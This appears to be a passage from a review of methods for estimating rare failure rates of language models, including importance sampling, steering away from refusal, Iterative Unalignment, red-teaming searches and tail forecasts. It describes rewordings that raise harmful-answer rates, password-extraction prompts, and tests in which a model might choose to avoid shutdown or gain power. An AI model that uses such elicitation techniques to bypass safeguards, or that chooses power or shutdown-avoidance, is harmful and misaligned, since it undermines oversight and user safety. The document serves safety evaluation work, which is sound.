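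Splitting did best at α = 1.5, though only slightly better than recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, and it did best at α = 2 because that setting penalises overestimates less. An evaluator who considers false reassurance much worse than a false alarm might therefore prefer recombination, even where splitting is less biased.

Neither method is accurate enough to rely on for a single target. Splitting's average penalty on the one-layer model was 17, the same as if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, though a few very poor estimates probably account for much of it. In repeated tests, the standard deviation of splitting's errors across targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Repeated estimates for the same target were nearly identical, so repeating them would not have revealed these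 errors.

Some of the disagreement comes from the reference probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5.

The assumed distribution of activations is a more fundamental problem. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy its tails were. With the heaviest tails, no estimate was too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. One was with the tails used in the main experiment, six were with somewhat lighter tails, and 11 were with a normal distribution. We can't tell from the recorded activations which tails are right, because 65,536 inputs contain few or no examples from the region that matters.

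The assumption that the tails are independent in each coordinate may also be wrong. A distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together corrected the one large underestimate from the main setting. The sampler can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and failures there would count towards the estimate even though they could never occur. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as recombination for each target.

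### Searches that count failing tests

Developers often want examples of failures more than an estimate of their rate. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program from BMW and the Technical University of Munich that looks for failures in applications built on language models. The program represents each request by its content (such as the type of restaurant), its style (such as politeness or slang) and any errors (such as misspellings). One language model writes a request with the chosen features, the application answers, and another language model helps score the answer.

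The program then favours the feature combinations that produced the worst answers, swaps features between pairs of them, changes some features at random and tests the new combinations. Sorokin and colleagues tried it on unsafe requests to language models and on two in-car navigation assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW. It found 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

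As with any red teaming, the share of failing tests depends on the search as well as the application, so it does not estimate the application's failure rate. Suppose an application fails on 1% of feature combinations, and the search eventually learns to produce failures in 40% of its tests. A longer search would probably raise the overall share of failing tests, even though the application had not changed. A second application with fewer failures could even have a higher share, if its failures are similar and the search can easily get from one to the next.

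Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights. This is difficult for an evolutionary search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones and the program deletes requests that are too similar. But an evaluator could use the search results to build a proposal distribution that gives more probability to the feature values of known failures, then draw new combinations from it independently and keep any duplicates. If the same language model writes the requests in the same way under both the proposal and the distribution of real use, its probabilities cancel out of the weights, leaving only those of the features. The evaluator would still need to know how often each combination occurs in use, and any kind of failure that the search missed could remain rare under the proposal.

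If there are few features, an evaluator could test every combination instead of sampling. The safety experiment used eight features with 5,600 combinations. At five seconds per test, the figure Sorokin and colleagues use for a similar calculation, testing them all once would take about eight hours. The navigation experiments used 13 features with 11,664,000 combinations, which would take almost two years at the same speed. Even a complete pass would test only one wording of each combination, and the application might fail on another wording.

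## Experiments that estimate how often a single prompt goes wrong

The sampling experiments on small models varied the input and always took the model's most likely next token as its output. Four studies from 2026 instead keep the prompt x fixed and estimate q(x), the probability that a randomly sampled answer to that prompt is a failure.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues tested five models, including the two described earlier, by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The table compares the results with those for a single answer generated by picking the most likely token at each step. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the study counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

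| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most likely tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small number of runs can also produce the wrong ranking of models. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 runs per request the order reversed.

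The Olmo result suggests a limit on how many of these answers the judge could have flagged by mistake. If false flags fell evenly across requests, a rate above 2 in 100,000 answers would have marked more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. The same rate would explain flags on at most 17.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, far fewer than the 74.0% that were flagged. This is only suggestive, because a judge's error rate can differ greatly between models.

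### A steered model as the proposal

The random samples total 3.13 million answers per model. To reduce the number needed, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the target model.

A model's average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction in activation space linked to refusal. Weakening the activations along this direction, a technique called steering, makes the model refuse less often. The evaluator samples answers from the steered model and reweights the harmful ones as usual.

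Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the target's own harmful answers less, so the weights become uneven. Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the target. One blends the two models' probabilities at every token. The other switches to the target model after a fixed number of tokens, so later tokens have a ratio of 1 and don't affect the weight. In the earlier illustration, where each squared ratio averaged 1.05, switching after 20 tokens would reduce the average squared weight of a 100-token answer from 131 to 2.7.

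Blending the models at every token protects less against large weights than the defensive mixing described earlier. If the target model has a 10% share of the blend, the ratio at each token cannot exceed 10, but the weight of the whole answer is the product of these ratios and can be much larger. Defensive mixing chooses between the models once per answer, so the same 10% share limits the weight of the whole answer to 10.

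To choose the settings, the program samples answers from many random combinations and weights the harmful answers. It then selects the combination that gives those answers the lowest cross-entropy. Angell and colleagues did this on 10% of the requests and used the selected combination for all of that model's requests.

With 1,000 steered answers per request, most estimates came close to those from 10,000 direct runs. The study reports that steering reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall. For example, a probability of around one in 10,000 can be estimated from 500 samples.

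The direct runs are a weak reference for probabilities as low as one in 10,000, because 10,000 runs produce only one such failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests that never failed in the direct runs. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once and being included, and its direct estimate is then at least ten times too high. The comparison is more convincing for probabilities of one in 1,000 or more, although ten failures in 10,000 runs still leave a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

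Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter users or invent facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was the rarer fault.

### The effect of rewording

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to bypass safety training, but the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude.

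When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million. Asking instead for the "leading method" of encouraging xenophobic "stances" raised the estimate to 28%. If users were equally likely to choose the original or any of the 25 alternative wordings, the average probability would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

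Direct sampling confirmed that wording affects whether a request draws a harmful answer. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk of a harmful answer. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

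The lowest estimates are much less certain. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated failure rate of 5 in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling. Importance sampling usually underestimates when it uses too few samples, and a proposal distribution chosen for all requests together may fit some of them poorly.

Differences between prompts also limit how much an evaluator gains by measuring each prompt precisely. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails on 28% of runs and the others never fail. By the variance formula for repeated runs, compared with running each prompt once, knowing each sampled prompt's exact failure probability would cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of only 3.6. If every prompt had the same tiny failure probability, measuring one prompt exactly would be enough. Importance sampling on outputs therefore helps most when failures are spread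 over many prompts.

Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result on new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the formula gave reliable predictions for the other 70%. However, rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups, so this tested new wordings more than new requests. The method also cannot extrapolate to predict a probability above the highest one in the evaluation set.

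### Changing the model's weights

To choose a steered proposal, an evaluator needs harmful answers to compare, but even the steered models may produce none. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the target model to produce the rare event.

They tested it mainly on a simple kind of event, in which GPT-2 Small continues the words "Once upon a time" and a particular token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The training works as follows:

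1. Generate 128 texts from the proposal, which starts out identical to the target model.
2. At every position in these texts, calculate the logarithm of the probability that the proposal gives the chosen token, whether or not the token appears. The average is the surrogate, S.
3. At every position, measure how far the proposal's probabilities for the next token have moved from the target's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum is the penalty, R.
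4. Change the proposal's weights slightly to increase S − λR, averaged over the texts, where λ is the strength of the penalty.
5. Adjust λ according to the effective sample size, and repeat from step 1.

The surrogate is differentiable, so the evaluator can calculate which changes to the weights will increase it, even when none of the 128 texts contains the token. Training can therefore start before any failure has been found. After 300 rounds, the evaluator freezes the proposal and draws new texts for the importance-sampling estimate.

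The penalty keeps the proposal from producing the token in only a few easily learned contexts. Step 5 strengthens it when the weights become too uneven. Until the token appears in 10% of the texts, the program compares the effective sample size of the whole batch with a target of 0.5% of the batch. The effective size of 128 texts is always at least one, or 0.8% of the batch, which is above the target, so at this stage the rule can only weaken the penalty. After that, the target is an effective size equal to 10% of the texts that contain the token. If 40 texts contain it, the target is equivalent to four equally weighted texts.

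With any proposal distribution, the effective sample size can stay high while the samples miss a whole group of failures. Coverage depends mostly on the surrogate, which has to score every important kind of failure highly. Scoring some harmless texts highly is acceptable because it only wastes samples. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could score any attempt to issue the delete command highly.

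### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues chose simple events so that they could check very low probabilities. Instead of counting texts that contain the token, they add up the probability the model gives it at each position until it first appears:

Σ p(token | text so far).

The average of this sum over ordinary texts is exactly the probability that the token appears. Every text contributes to the average, even if the token never occurs. With 1,024,000 texts, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by counting occurrences would take about 10¹¹ texts.

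The full evaluation covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Some events required three tokens, either in a given order or in any order. Others required a text to exceed a profanity score. The table shows how many texts were needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. All events in the table use ten-token texts, and the last column accounts for training the proposal.

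| Event | Probability | Texts, direct sampling | Texts, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in texts | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87.3 million | 349 | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
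| "the", "was", "people" in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 113 times | 0.42 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, computing time fell by an average factor of more than 800 at all three text lengths and every accuracy level shown. The saving was much smaller for combinations of tokens. For the event in the last row, training took more computing time than it saved.

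A factor of ten is a loose standard. Direct sampling meets it once it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes 3/p texts for a failure of probability p. Using only 128 texts after training, Iterative Unalignment had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15, on events below one in ten million. If the true probability were one in 100 million, an error of that size would give an estimate of about one in 1.5 billion or one in 6.7 million, and one estimate in 20 would be further off.

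Uneven weights appear to cause most of this error. In one test, 26% of the proposal's texts contained a token whose true probability was 1.4 in 100 million. If those texts had equal weights, 128 samples would give a relative standard error of only 15%.

Summing token probabilities is a better way to estimate how often a single token appears than Iterative Unalignment. For the event with a probability of 4 in a billion, the sum would give a relative standard error of about 66% with only 128 ordinary texts. Iterative Unalignment is meant for failures that no such sum can describe, but those failures also have no reference value to check its estimates against. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues kept a proposal trained on one token and changed the event by adding required or alternative tokens. The error grew as the event became less like the one the surrogate described.

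### Rewriting the end of a text

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Jake McAllister Dorman and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, uses a method from statistical physics that doesn't train or alter the model. A sampler starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random position and has the model write a new ending. The new text replaces the old one if its score is higher. If its score is lower by d, it does so with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias.

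In the long run, this sampler visits texts in proportion to

p(x) · e^(b·s(x)),

where p(x) is the model's probability of the text and s(x) is its score. The evaluator runs it at several strengths, starting with a weak bias. The ranges of scores at neighbouring strengths overlap, which allows a program to combine the runs with some direct samples and work out how common each score is without the bias.

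Dorman and colleagues applied this to TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often it wrote text that was hard to read, as scored by a formula based on letters per word and words per sentence. Direct sampling and the biased sampler each generated roughly 400 million tokens. The biased sampler gave estimates for scores so rare that direct sampling never produced them. It also gave narrower intervals for many other scores.

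Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference for these rarest scores. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the estimates changed by almost their full value, so they considered the estimates reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Many of the highest-scoring samples were stories in which the model repeated a syllable dozens of times, producing one very long word. The formula rates such a story as very difficult because it counts letters per word. An evaluator could catch many of these texts with a simple filter for repeated tokens, but she would need a different score to estimate the probability of sophisticated prose.

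Yang and colleagues later compared the method with Iterative Unalignment on their own single-token events. They gave the method 38% more computing time than a complete Iterative Unalignment estimate with 128 texts, and used their surrogate as its score.

| Reference probability | Texts with the token, biased sampler | Estimate, biased sampler | Texts with the token, Iterative Unalignment | Estimate, Iterative Unalignment |
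|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | None | 0 | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | None | 0 | 34.5% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | None | 0 | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The biased sampler did about as well on the two more common events and found none of the three rarer ones. Part of the reason may be that the bias was too weak. It made the first token only 1.7 times as common as in direct sampling, and the second about six times. Yang and colleagues used the same ten bias strengths, up to 1, for every event and did not tune them. A stronger bias might have reached rarer events, although the sampler would also have rejected more of the new endings. The test shows that the sampler's usual convergence check can look normal even when the sampler has missed the event completely.

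### Copying and merging unfinished answers

Weighted Ensemble, Liu and colleagues' splitting method, also samples only from the target model. All answers start with equal weight. Each time the program regroups the unfinished answers, it usually gives every group the same number of runs. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

Within a group, the program draws answers at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. An answer may therefore receive several copies or none. If the group has total weight W and receives n copies, each copy gets the weight W/n. An answer with weight w has a w/W chance in each draw, so the expected total weight of its copies is

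n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

Each answer's average weight stays the same however the evaluator forms the groups or divides the runs among them, so even a poor grouping leaves the estimate unbiased.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 answers to a prompt and 10 of them begin suspiciously. The suspicious answers fail once in 1,000 runs and the others never fail, so the overall probability of failure is one in 100,000. The program puts the 10 suspicious answers in one group and the other 990 in another, then gives each group 500 copies. Each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.00002.

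The evaluator now has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 1% for 1,000 direct runs. The variance of her estimate is about 44 times smaller. If the signal were useless, meaning the 10 answers were no more likely to fail than the rest, half of the runs would go to a group with only 1% of the probability, and the variance would be almost twice that of direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways to group unfinished texts, by a score for the text and by the model's internal representations. They cite earlier evidence that these representations can help predict, after only a few tokens, whether the finished answer will be safe. They report that Weighted Ensemble made estimates more efficient and more reliable for both small and large models on several safety-related tasks, including the generation of toxic stories.

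The samples also remain usable if the evaluator changes her definition of failure. Their weights don't depend on the definition, so she can judge the same answers again and get another unbiased estimate. A proposal trained for the old definition may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure. Reusing the answers helps when human checks reveal that a judge has been flagging the wrong thing. However, the groups may suit the new definition less well, which would increase the variance.

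### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the target model | Failures needed to set it up | Guidance towards failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal | Weights | Yes, to choose the settings | Activations on contrasting examples |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | No | A differentiable surrogate |
| Biased rewriting | New endings for partial answers | No | A graded score for finished answers |
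| Weighted Ensemble | New endings for partial answers, and internal representations if these guide the grouping | No | A graded signal for unfinished answers |

Steering and Iterative Unalignment both alter the target model, so an outside evaluator can use them only if the model's weights are available. Both also need the unaltered target's probability for every token the altered model wrote. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work could build proposals from an interface that accepts the start of an answer and returns token probabilities, but they did not try this.

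Dorman and colleagues say that biased rewriting can run through an ordinary interface because it needs only completions. However, the interface must let the evaluator supply the first part of the model's answer, which many commercial chat services do not allow. A hidden chain of reasoning is also a problem, because the evaluator must see the text to cut it. Weighted Ensemble could work under the same conditions if a separate program scored the unfinished answers. If the interface accepts only complete prompts, direct sampling is still possible.

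Dorman and colleagues used about 400 million tokens to test one prompt for one property. At $10 per million tokens, the same test on a commercial model would cost $4,000, and a different wording of the prompt would require another test. Much of that effort went into mapping the whole range of scores, so estimating a single probability might cost less.

The first three methods were not tested on the most capable models. Angell and colleagues tested models no larger than Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and did not test reasoning models or multi-turn conversations. Yang and colleagues tested models up to Gemma-2 and texts of up to 50 tokens. Dorman and colleagues tested texts of up to 100 tokens from a model with 8 million parameters. Liu and colleagues included large modern models, but their method, like the others, estimates the probability that a single response to a fixed prompt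 fails.

A long agent task, in which a model takes many actions with software tools, would be harder for all four. An agent may write many thousands of tokens, which would probably make importance weights even more uneven. Training a proposal would also take far longer. Iterative Unalignment generated 38,400 texts to train each proposal for a single-token event. If each text were a ten-minute agent run, generating them would take 267 days of machine time.

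Weighted Ensemble and biased rewriting need neither the weights nor the training, but they have to restart a task from the middle. Copying the words is enough to restart a text, but to restart an agent's task, the evaluator would also have to restore the files, web pages and programs that the agent has already changed.

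## Experiments that extrapolate from common failures to rare ones

An evaluator who can't observe enough rare failures can measure something more common and extrapolate from it. Researchers have extrapolated from a small number of prompts to the much larger number that a model receives after release, and from a less safe version of a model, which fails often, to the model itself.

### Forecasts from the ten riskiest prompts

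Jones and colleagues work with q(x), the probability that a run on prompt x fails, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failures, but some of those prompts are still closer to failing than others. The method uses the highest values of q(x) in the test to forecast the highest value among n prompts in deployment. It turns each probability into a score,

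ψ = −ln(−ln q).

The score is −2.6 for a probability q of one in a million and 0.4 for one half. It rises without limit as q approaches 1, so the extrapolation never gives a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The i-th highest of m scores has an S of about i/m, so the evaluator can fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting S to 1/n then gives the forecast for n prompts:

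ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts lie exactly on such a line, and that the riskiest prompt fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the tenth riskiest with probability 10⁻⁸. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 then multiplies the exponent by 0.75, and on a straight line every further factor of ten does the same. The forecast failure probability for the riskiest prompt is therefore 10^(−4.5), or 0.003%, among 10,000 prompts and 10^(−3.375), or 0.042%, among 100,000.

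Extreme-value theory partly supports the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three kinds of distribution, and the line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training. The analogy makes the choice plausible, but tests are needed to show whether it works.

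### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model, so they could measure values of q(x) far too small to observe by sampling.

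A separate test covered failures that occur without an attacker. The model received one of 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or prevent its shutdown.

The table shows the average error on a logarithmic scale, converted to a factor. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

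| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q(x) among up to 90,000 prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts with q(x) above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Probability of at least one failure in up to 500,000 runs | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a bad choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The scores of ordinary prompts are evidently of little use for predicting those of the riskiest ones. But the line is imprecise too. Its forecasts of the highest q(x) were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these large errors probably concern probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Larger evaluation sets reduced the typical error, to a factor of about 20 with 1,000 prompts.

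Most harmful answers have no fixed wording, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues ran each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest per-prompt failure rate, q(x), were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. When no evaluation prompt failed more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecasts correctly predicted that one would in 75% of cases.

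This version takes 100,000 runs to test 1,000 evaluation prompts 100 times each, ten times as many as running all 10,000 deployment prompts once. The extra runs would be worthwhile only if the line held over a much longer range. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested.

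The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same distribution. Attackers who change their prompts when the first ones fail would break this assumption.

### Why most forecasts are too high

The forecasts of the highest q(x) were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain this tendency by splitting the error into parts:

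forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + remainder.

The rank term T appears even if the true tail is straight. The ten highest scores scatter randomly around the line, and least squares treats this scatter as error in ln S rather than in the scores. The fitted line is therefore too flat on average and reaches 1/n at too high a score.

With ten fitted scores, the average forecast is too high by 0.8 units when deployment has ten times as many prompts as the evaluation, 1.5 units when it has 100 times as many, and 2.3 units when it has 1,000 times as many. A unit is the amount by which the true score rises when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the example above, a unit is 0.125, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would typically be three to four times too high. A million simulated tests matched these theoretical biases. Changing the model cannot remove the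 bias in these units, because it depends only on the number of fitted scores and the ratio of deployment to evaluation prompts.

C is the curvature term. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the random scatter but increases the error from curvature, because the fit covers a longer stretch of the tail.

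### When the evaluation set misses a failure mode

The occupancy term, G, can outweigh the others. It applies when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest and missing from the evaluation set. G is then the gap between the highest score of that kind and the highest score of any ordinary prompt.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, the model will receive 100,000, and a risky kind makes up 0.00003 of them. The probability that the evaluation includes none is

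(1 − 0.00003)^1,000 = 97%,

and the probability that deployment includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 = 95%.

Both happen 92% of the time. Suppose also that prompts of this kind fail half the time and that all other prompts follow the earlier example. The forecast for the highest q(x) is 0.042%. The true value is 50%, about 1,200 times as high. Deployment will include an average of three of these prompts, so the chance of at least one failure is about 78%.

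The evaluator cannot detect the risky kind of prompt from the ten highest scores, because they would look the same if that kind did not exist. Correcting the forecast from past errors doesn't help for the same reason. She could learn from an estimate of unseen probability that untested kinds of prompt are likely to appear, but not whether they are dangerous.

She would have to test about 100,000 prompts, as many as the model will receive in deployment, for a 95% chance of including even one such prompt. A single one would not be enough for a good forecast, because one outlier among ten points tilts the line unpredictably. The line describes the risky kind of prompt only when nearly all of the top ten are of that kind, which requires testing well over 333,000 prompts.

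### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the evaluation set, and compare its forecast with the highest scores in the deployment set. The squared error serves as the training loss. Training on this loss alone often makes a model more predictable but worse, because when the forecast is too high, raising the actual risk also reduces the error. They therefore block any part of an update that would increase the risk on a prompt.

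One experiment used a password game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, had to keep secret a one-word password in its instructions. About 0.3% of the prompts contained strings that a search program had optimised to extract the password. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. On passwords not used in training, the forecast probability for the riskiest prompt was typically off by a factor of about 1.8, down from about 57.

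Training the model directly to keep the password secret reduced leaks just as much, but improved the forecasts less and changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times as much. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, the typical error fell only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9.

The other test bed was a program that finds its way across an 8 × 8 grid. About one layout in 650 was full of traps, so an evaluation set of 96 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained three on average. The new loss reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, and training directly for better performance on the same layouts reduced it 15-fold. After a correction based on past errors, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

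In both experiments, the training pool contained the rare kind of failure, and the final test used new passwords with the same type of attack. The remedy may therefore help with a known kind of failure that a small evaluation set misses, but neither experiment shows that it helps with a kind nobody has found yet.

### Tails in real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, to see what tails look like outside constructed examples. For each of several scores, they used a sample of 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest value among 50,000. The table shows the average error in the units defined above. A straight tail would give an average error of +0.8.

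| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity rating | +2.5 |
| Length of the reply | +1.9 |
| Average improbability per token | +0.8 |
| Probability that the reply begins with an offensive word | +0.4 |
| Total improbability of the reply | −0.7 |

Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute much of the excess to scores that have a maximum. The extrapolated line keeps rising, while the actual scores bunch together just below that maximum. The fifth forecast, for the total improbability of a reply, was too low on average, and its individual forecasts varied enormously.

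An evaluator therefore can't assume a forecast is conservative without knowing the shape of the tail, which differs between scores. These results also provide little evidence about very rare kinds of prompt. The largest set contained 602,365 prompts, so a kind that makes up one in a million prompts would be missing from it more often than not.

### From a less safe version to the model itself

The other kind of extrapolation keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, on which the failure is common. Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, mixes the two versions. For each possible next token u, the mixed model's probability is proportional to

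p_safe(u)^(1−λ) · p_unsafe(u)^λ.

The interpolated model is the target model at λ = 0 and the less safe version at λ = 1. If a harmful token has odds of one to a million in the target model and one to one in the less safe version, its odds at λ = 0.5 are one to a thousand.

The evaluator starts near the target model and increases λ in small steps, with ten runs at each, until about half of the answers are failures. She then works back towards the target model with up to 100 runs per step, stopping when a step has no failures. She fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends it to λ = 0. The logarithm of the token odds is linear in λ by construction, but the logarithm of the failure rate for complete answers need not be, so the method depends on an observed regularity.

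The first experiment used Qwen 3 4B and a copy that lacks the internal direction linked to refusal. The prompts were harmful requests on which the original had not failed in 100 runs. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to distinguish prompts that failed at least once in 100,000 runs from those that never did. This comparison measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates. As in the earlier test with 10,000 runs per request, rare false flags by the judge could distort the reference results from the 100,000 runs.

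### Rate and slope from a single batch

Reichherzer and colleagues introduced ALE ("Amplify, Locate, Estimate") in October 2026. It applies the same formula to a model before and after safety fine-tuning. Because even the original model may fail too rarely to measure, they let λ go above 1, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions and produces a model less safe than either.

In their example of code that compares secret tokens, they first fitted a line by hand to measurements at four values of λ. This took 4,096 runs, about 87 times fewer than direct sampling, and the line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the measured rates for both versions. They attributed part of this accuracy to luck and designed ALE to use a single, systematically chosen measuring point.

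To find that point without a judge, ALE generates a small batch of answers at each of several values of λ, 128 in the secret-token example. From the token probabilities it calculates D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the amplified model's answers and the original's. If the only thing that changed were the share of answers that fail, from P₁ in the original to P in the amplified model, D would equal

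P ln(P/P₁) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − P₁)).

Once nearly every answer fails, D levels off at −ln P₁. A plateau at 9.2, for instance, would correspond to an original failure rate of one in 10,000. ALE uses the plateau and the formula to convert each D into a rough failure rate. These rates are unreliable because D also includes changes in the answers' wording, so ALE uses them only to find where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line. It then picks the highest λ on that stretch, just before the curve bends towards 100%.

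The judge then labels a new batch of about 1,000 answers at this λ*. The share of failures gives the rate P*. The slope comes from the failing answers themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average, over failing answers, of how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with λ. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, this is

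Σₜ [d(yₜ) − average of d at position t],

where d is the logarithm of a token's probability in the less safe version minus its logarithm in the safer one, and the average is over the amplified model's choices. With s as the average of these sums over the failing answers, the estimate for any lower λ is

P(λ) = P* · e^(−s(λ* − λ)).

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at λ* = 5.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about one in 95,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the line were slightly curved, with the slope changing by 0.1 per unit of λ, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 4.5. The batch can reveal curvature at λ* but not at lower values of λ.

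### Four misses out of 41

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to write more secure code. Forty-one targets, each a combination of a model version and a coding task, had at least five failures in a direct count. Twenty-nine involved single expressions and 12 involved complete functions from a security benchmark. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, at failure rates down to about 0.00001. The median error was a factor of about 1.4.

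On 32 of the single-expression targets, including some outside the main comparison, a line fitted to four values of λ had a median error of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE with the same number of labels. For 30 of a larger set of 49 such targets, 1,024 direct runs would have shown no failures.

Two of the four misses were single expressions, which the study doesn't discuss individually. The other two were functions, and the table compares each with another version of the model on the same task. "Reweighted" is an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

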